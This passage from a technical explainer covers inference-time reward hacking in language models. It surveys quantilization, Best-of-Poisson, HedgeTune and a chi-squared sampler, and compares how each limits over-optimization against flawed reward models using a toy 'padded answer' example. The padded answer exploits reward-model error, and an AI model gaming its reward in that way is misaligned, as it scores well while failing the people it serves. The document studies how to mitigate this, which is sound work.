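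Ordinary best-of-20 has the same 2% limit, because drawing 20 outputs can make any output at most 20 times as likely. If scores are accurate and normal with standard deviation 1, quantilization that draws from the top 5% gives an average true reward of 2.06, compared with 1.87 for best-of-20. But it cannot average more than 2.06 at this q, while best-of-1,000 would average 3.24.

The guarantee offers little protection if the exploits are common or a single one would do great harm. The padded egg answer makes up 5% of the base policy's outputs, so at q = 0.05 quantilization returns it every time. At q = 0.5, quantilization returns the brief answer 90% of the time and the padded one 10%, for an average true reward of 0.96. The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions, as with bounded rewards.

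### When more samples must eventually hurt

To choose N or β well, a developer needs to know where true reward starts to fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) examine how average true reward changes with an output's score quantile. If it decreases toward the top of the ranking, best-of-N must eventually get worse, since a larger N concentrates selection there. If it keeps rising to the top, as in the Gaussian model, their result predicts no eventual decline. Whether the decline is inevitable, as the name of their theorem suggests, therefore depends on the reward model.

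Average true reward can change direction more than once as N grows, although the theorem also rules this out for any bounded true reward. Suppose that outputs have a true reward of 1 if they fall between the 30th and 80th percentiles by score or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N then gives an average of 0.50 at N = 1, 0.55 at N = 2, 0.03 at N = 20 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so true reward rises, falls and rises again. The average does change direction at most once if true reward has a single peak across the percentiles.

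Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random before each selection. It takes one output plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest score. The winner lies below quantile u only if the first output does, with probability u, and all the others do too, with probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying these and taking the derivative gives the winner's density,

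(1 + μu) e^(−μ(1−u)).

For large μ, this rises almost exponentially with u, as the optimal policy under a KL penalty does when scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. When the two have the same average score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore imitate a KL-penalized policy without training one, by drawing an average of μ + 1 samples per answer. But best-of-Poisson still picks the highest-scored sample, so it fails when μ is too large, just as best-of-N does when N is too large.

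### Tuning with true rewards

HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, uses a sample of outputs with both scores and true rewards to choose how strongly to select. It converts the scores to quantiles and finds the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change average true reward. For soft best-of-N, this is where the covariance between true reward and score quantile among the selected outputs reaches zero. The same kind of condition marked the peak for KL-penalized training.

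The true rewards can come from people, a stronger language model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. It is hard to get enough of them for the highest-scoring outputs. Half of the outputs that best-of-1,000 returns come from the top 0.07% by score, and a random sample of 1,000 labeled outputs contains fewer than one such output on average. If true reward changes direction more than once as N grows, the algorithm may also settle on a low point or a minor peak. Computing the average true reward for every N the data can support would avoid this.

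Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set the score equal to true reward except among the highest-scored answers, where they made true reward fall as the score rose. When they did this to the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50 onward. The experiment shows how much true reward tuning can recover when the location of the errors is known.

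A more realistic test used small reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, with up to a quarter of the labels corrupted. Each reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuned soft best-of-N kept true reward at its peak in cases where it declined under ordinary best-of-N. For some reward models, any selection by score lowered true reward, so softer selection could limit the harm but could not do better than picking an answer at random.

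### How selection magnifies average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what any selection method can guarantee when a developer knows only the reward model's typical error on ordinary outputs. They measure this error by ε, the square root of the average squared error under the base policy. How much selection can magnify it depends on

C = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the outputs of policy π,

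which they call the coverage coefficient. A policy that always returns an output with base probability p has C = 1/p, so C is large when the base policy rarely produces the outputs in question. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under π is at most ε√C.

For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error among the selected outputs could be as large as 0.71 at N = 100. At N = 200 the limit reaches 1, the full range of the scale, so it no longer constrains the error. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall exactly on the outputs that best-of-N selects.

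Huang and colleagues compare each method with a better policy that the developer would like to match, and call the shortfall in true reward "regret". They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4, where C is the coverage coefficient of that better policy. For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output, and the second rises because the errors have more influence. With the best choice of N, regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, and in some cases no choice of N does better. Making the reward model a thousand times as accurate would therefore reduce regret by a factor of about a hundred, while the theoretical limit would shrink by a factor of a thousand. Best-of-N comes close to the limit if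 the better policy never raises any output's probability by a large factor.

### A sampler that does not degrade with more samples

Best-of-N uses N both to find good outputs and to control how strongly it selects. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose separates these roles. It maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, which equals (C − 1)/2. Since C limits how far selection can magnify the error, this penalty is a form of pessimism about the whole policy. The optimal policy is

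π(y) = π₀(y) max{0, U(y) − h}/β,

with the threshold h chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that score below h disappear, and above h the probability rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. The table compares this policy with the KL-penalized one in the egg example.

| | KL penalty, β = 0.5 | Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.1 |
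|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 64% | 83% | 2% | 63% |
| Padded answer | 24% | 15% | 98% | 37% |
| Vague answer | 12% | 2% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| Average score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 |
| Average true reward | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The two penalties measure distance differently, so they aren't equally conservative at the same β. At β = 0.5, though, the average scores are nearly the same, and the chi-squared policy has the higher true reward because it depends less on the rare padded answer. When scores lie between 0 and 1, this policy can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 the limit is 11, so exploits with a base probability of 0.1% can't exceed 1.1%. Under a KL penalty, the limit is about 22,000.

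To sample from this policy, the method draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate h. It then draws new outputs one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds h, and returns the first one it accepts. With rewards between 0 and 1, it needs somewhat more than 1/β samples. Drawing more makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't favor higher scores any further.

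The regret of this sampler is at most a constant times ε√C + βC + ε²/β for every sufficiently large N. Setting β to ε/√C brings the regret within a constant factor of the theoretical limit. If true reward happens to be high at small N, it can still fall as N grows, but not below the level this bound guarantees.

If β is too large, the policy stays close to the base policy even when the scores are right, so some improvement is lost. If β is too small, the last term of the bound grows and the protection disappears. The ideal β depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know. The method also adjusts each probability by a function of the score alone, so two outputs with equal scores get the same adjustment even if one is more reliable.

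Huang and colleagues tested the sampler on GSM8K with several base policies. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the sampler's hardly declined and in several cases reached a higher peak. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, however, the sampler struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of policy and reward model. Its main benefit may therefore be that developers don't have to find the right N. The number of samples it needs is also a practical obstacle. Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its win rate was low with 64 samples, the most they could generate. The original experiments used 8,192.

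*From Curiosity to Caution* compared its penalty with soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and the chi-squared sampler on GSM8K, and found that the penalty was the most stable as N grew. Combining the penalty with any of the softer methods was about as stable as using it alone. These results come from one dataset, and the predictor was trained on the same kind of problem. A policy whose ordinary answers already contain the flaw that the reward model most overrates would be a harder test.
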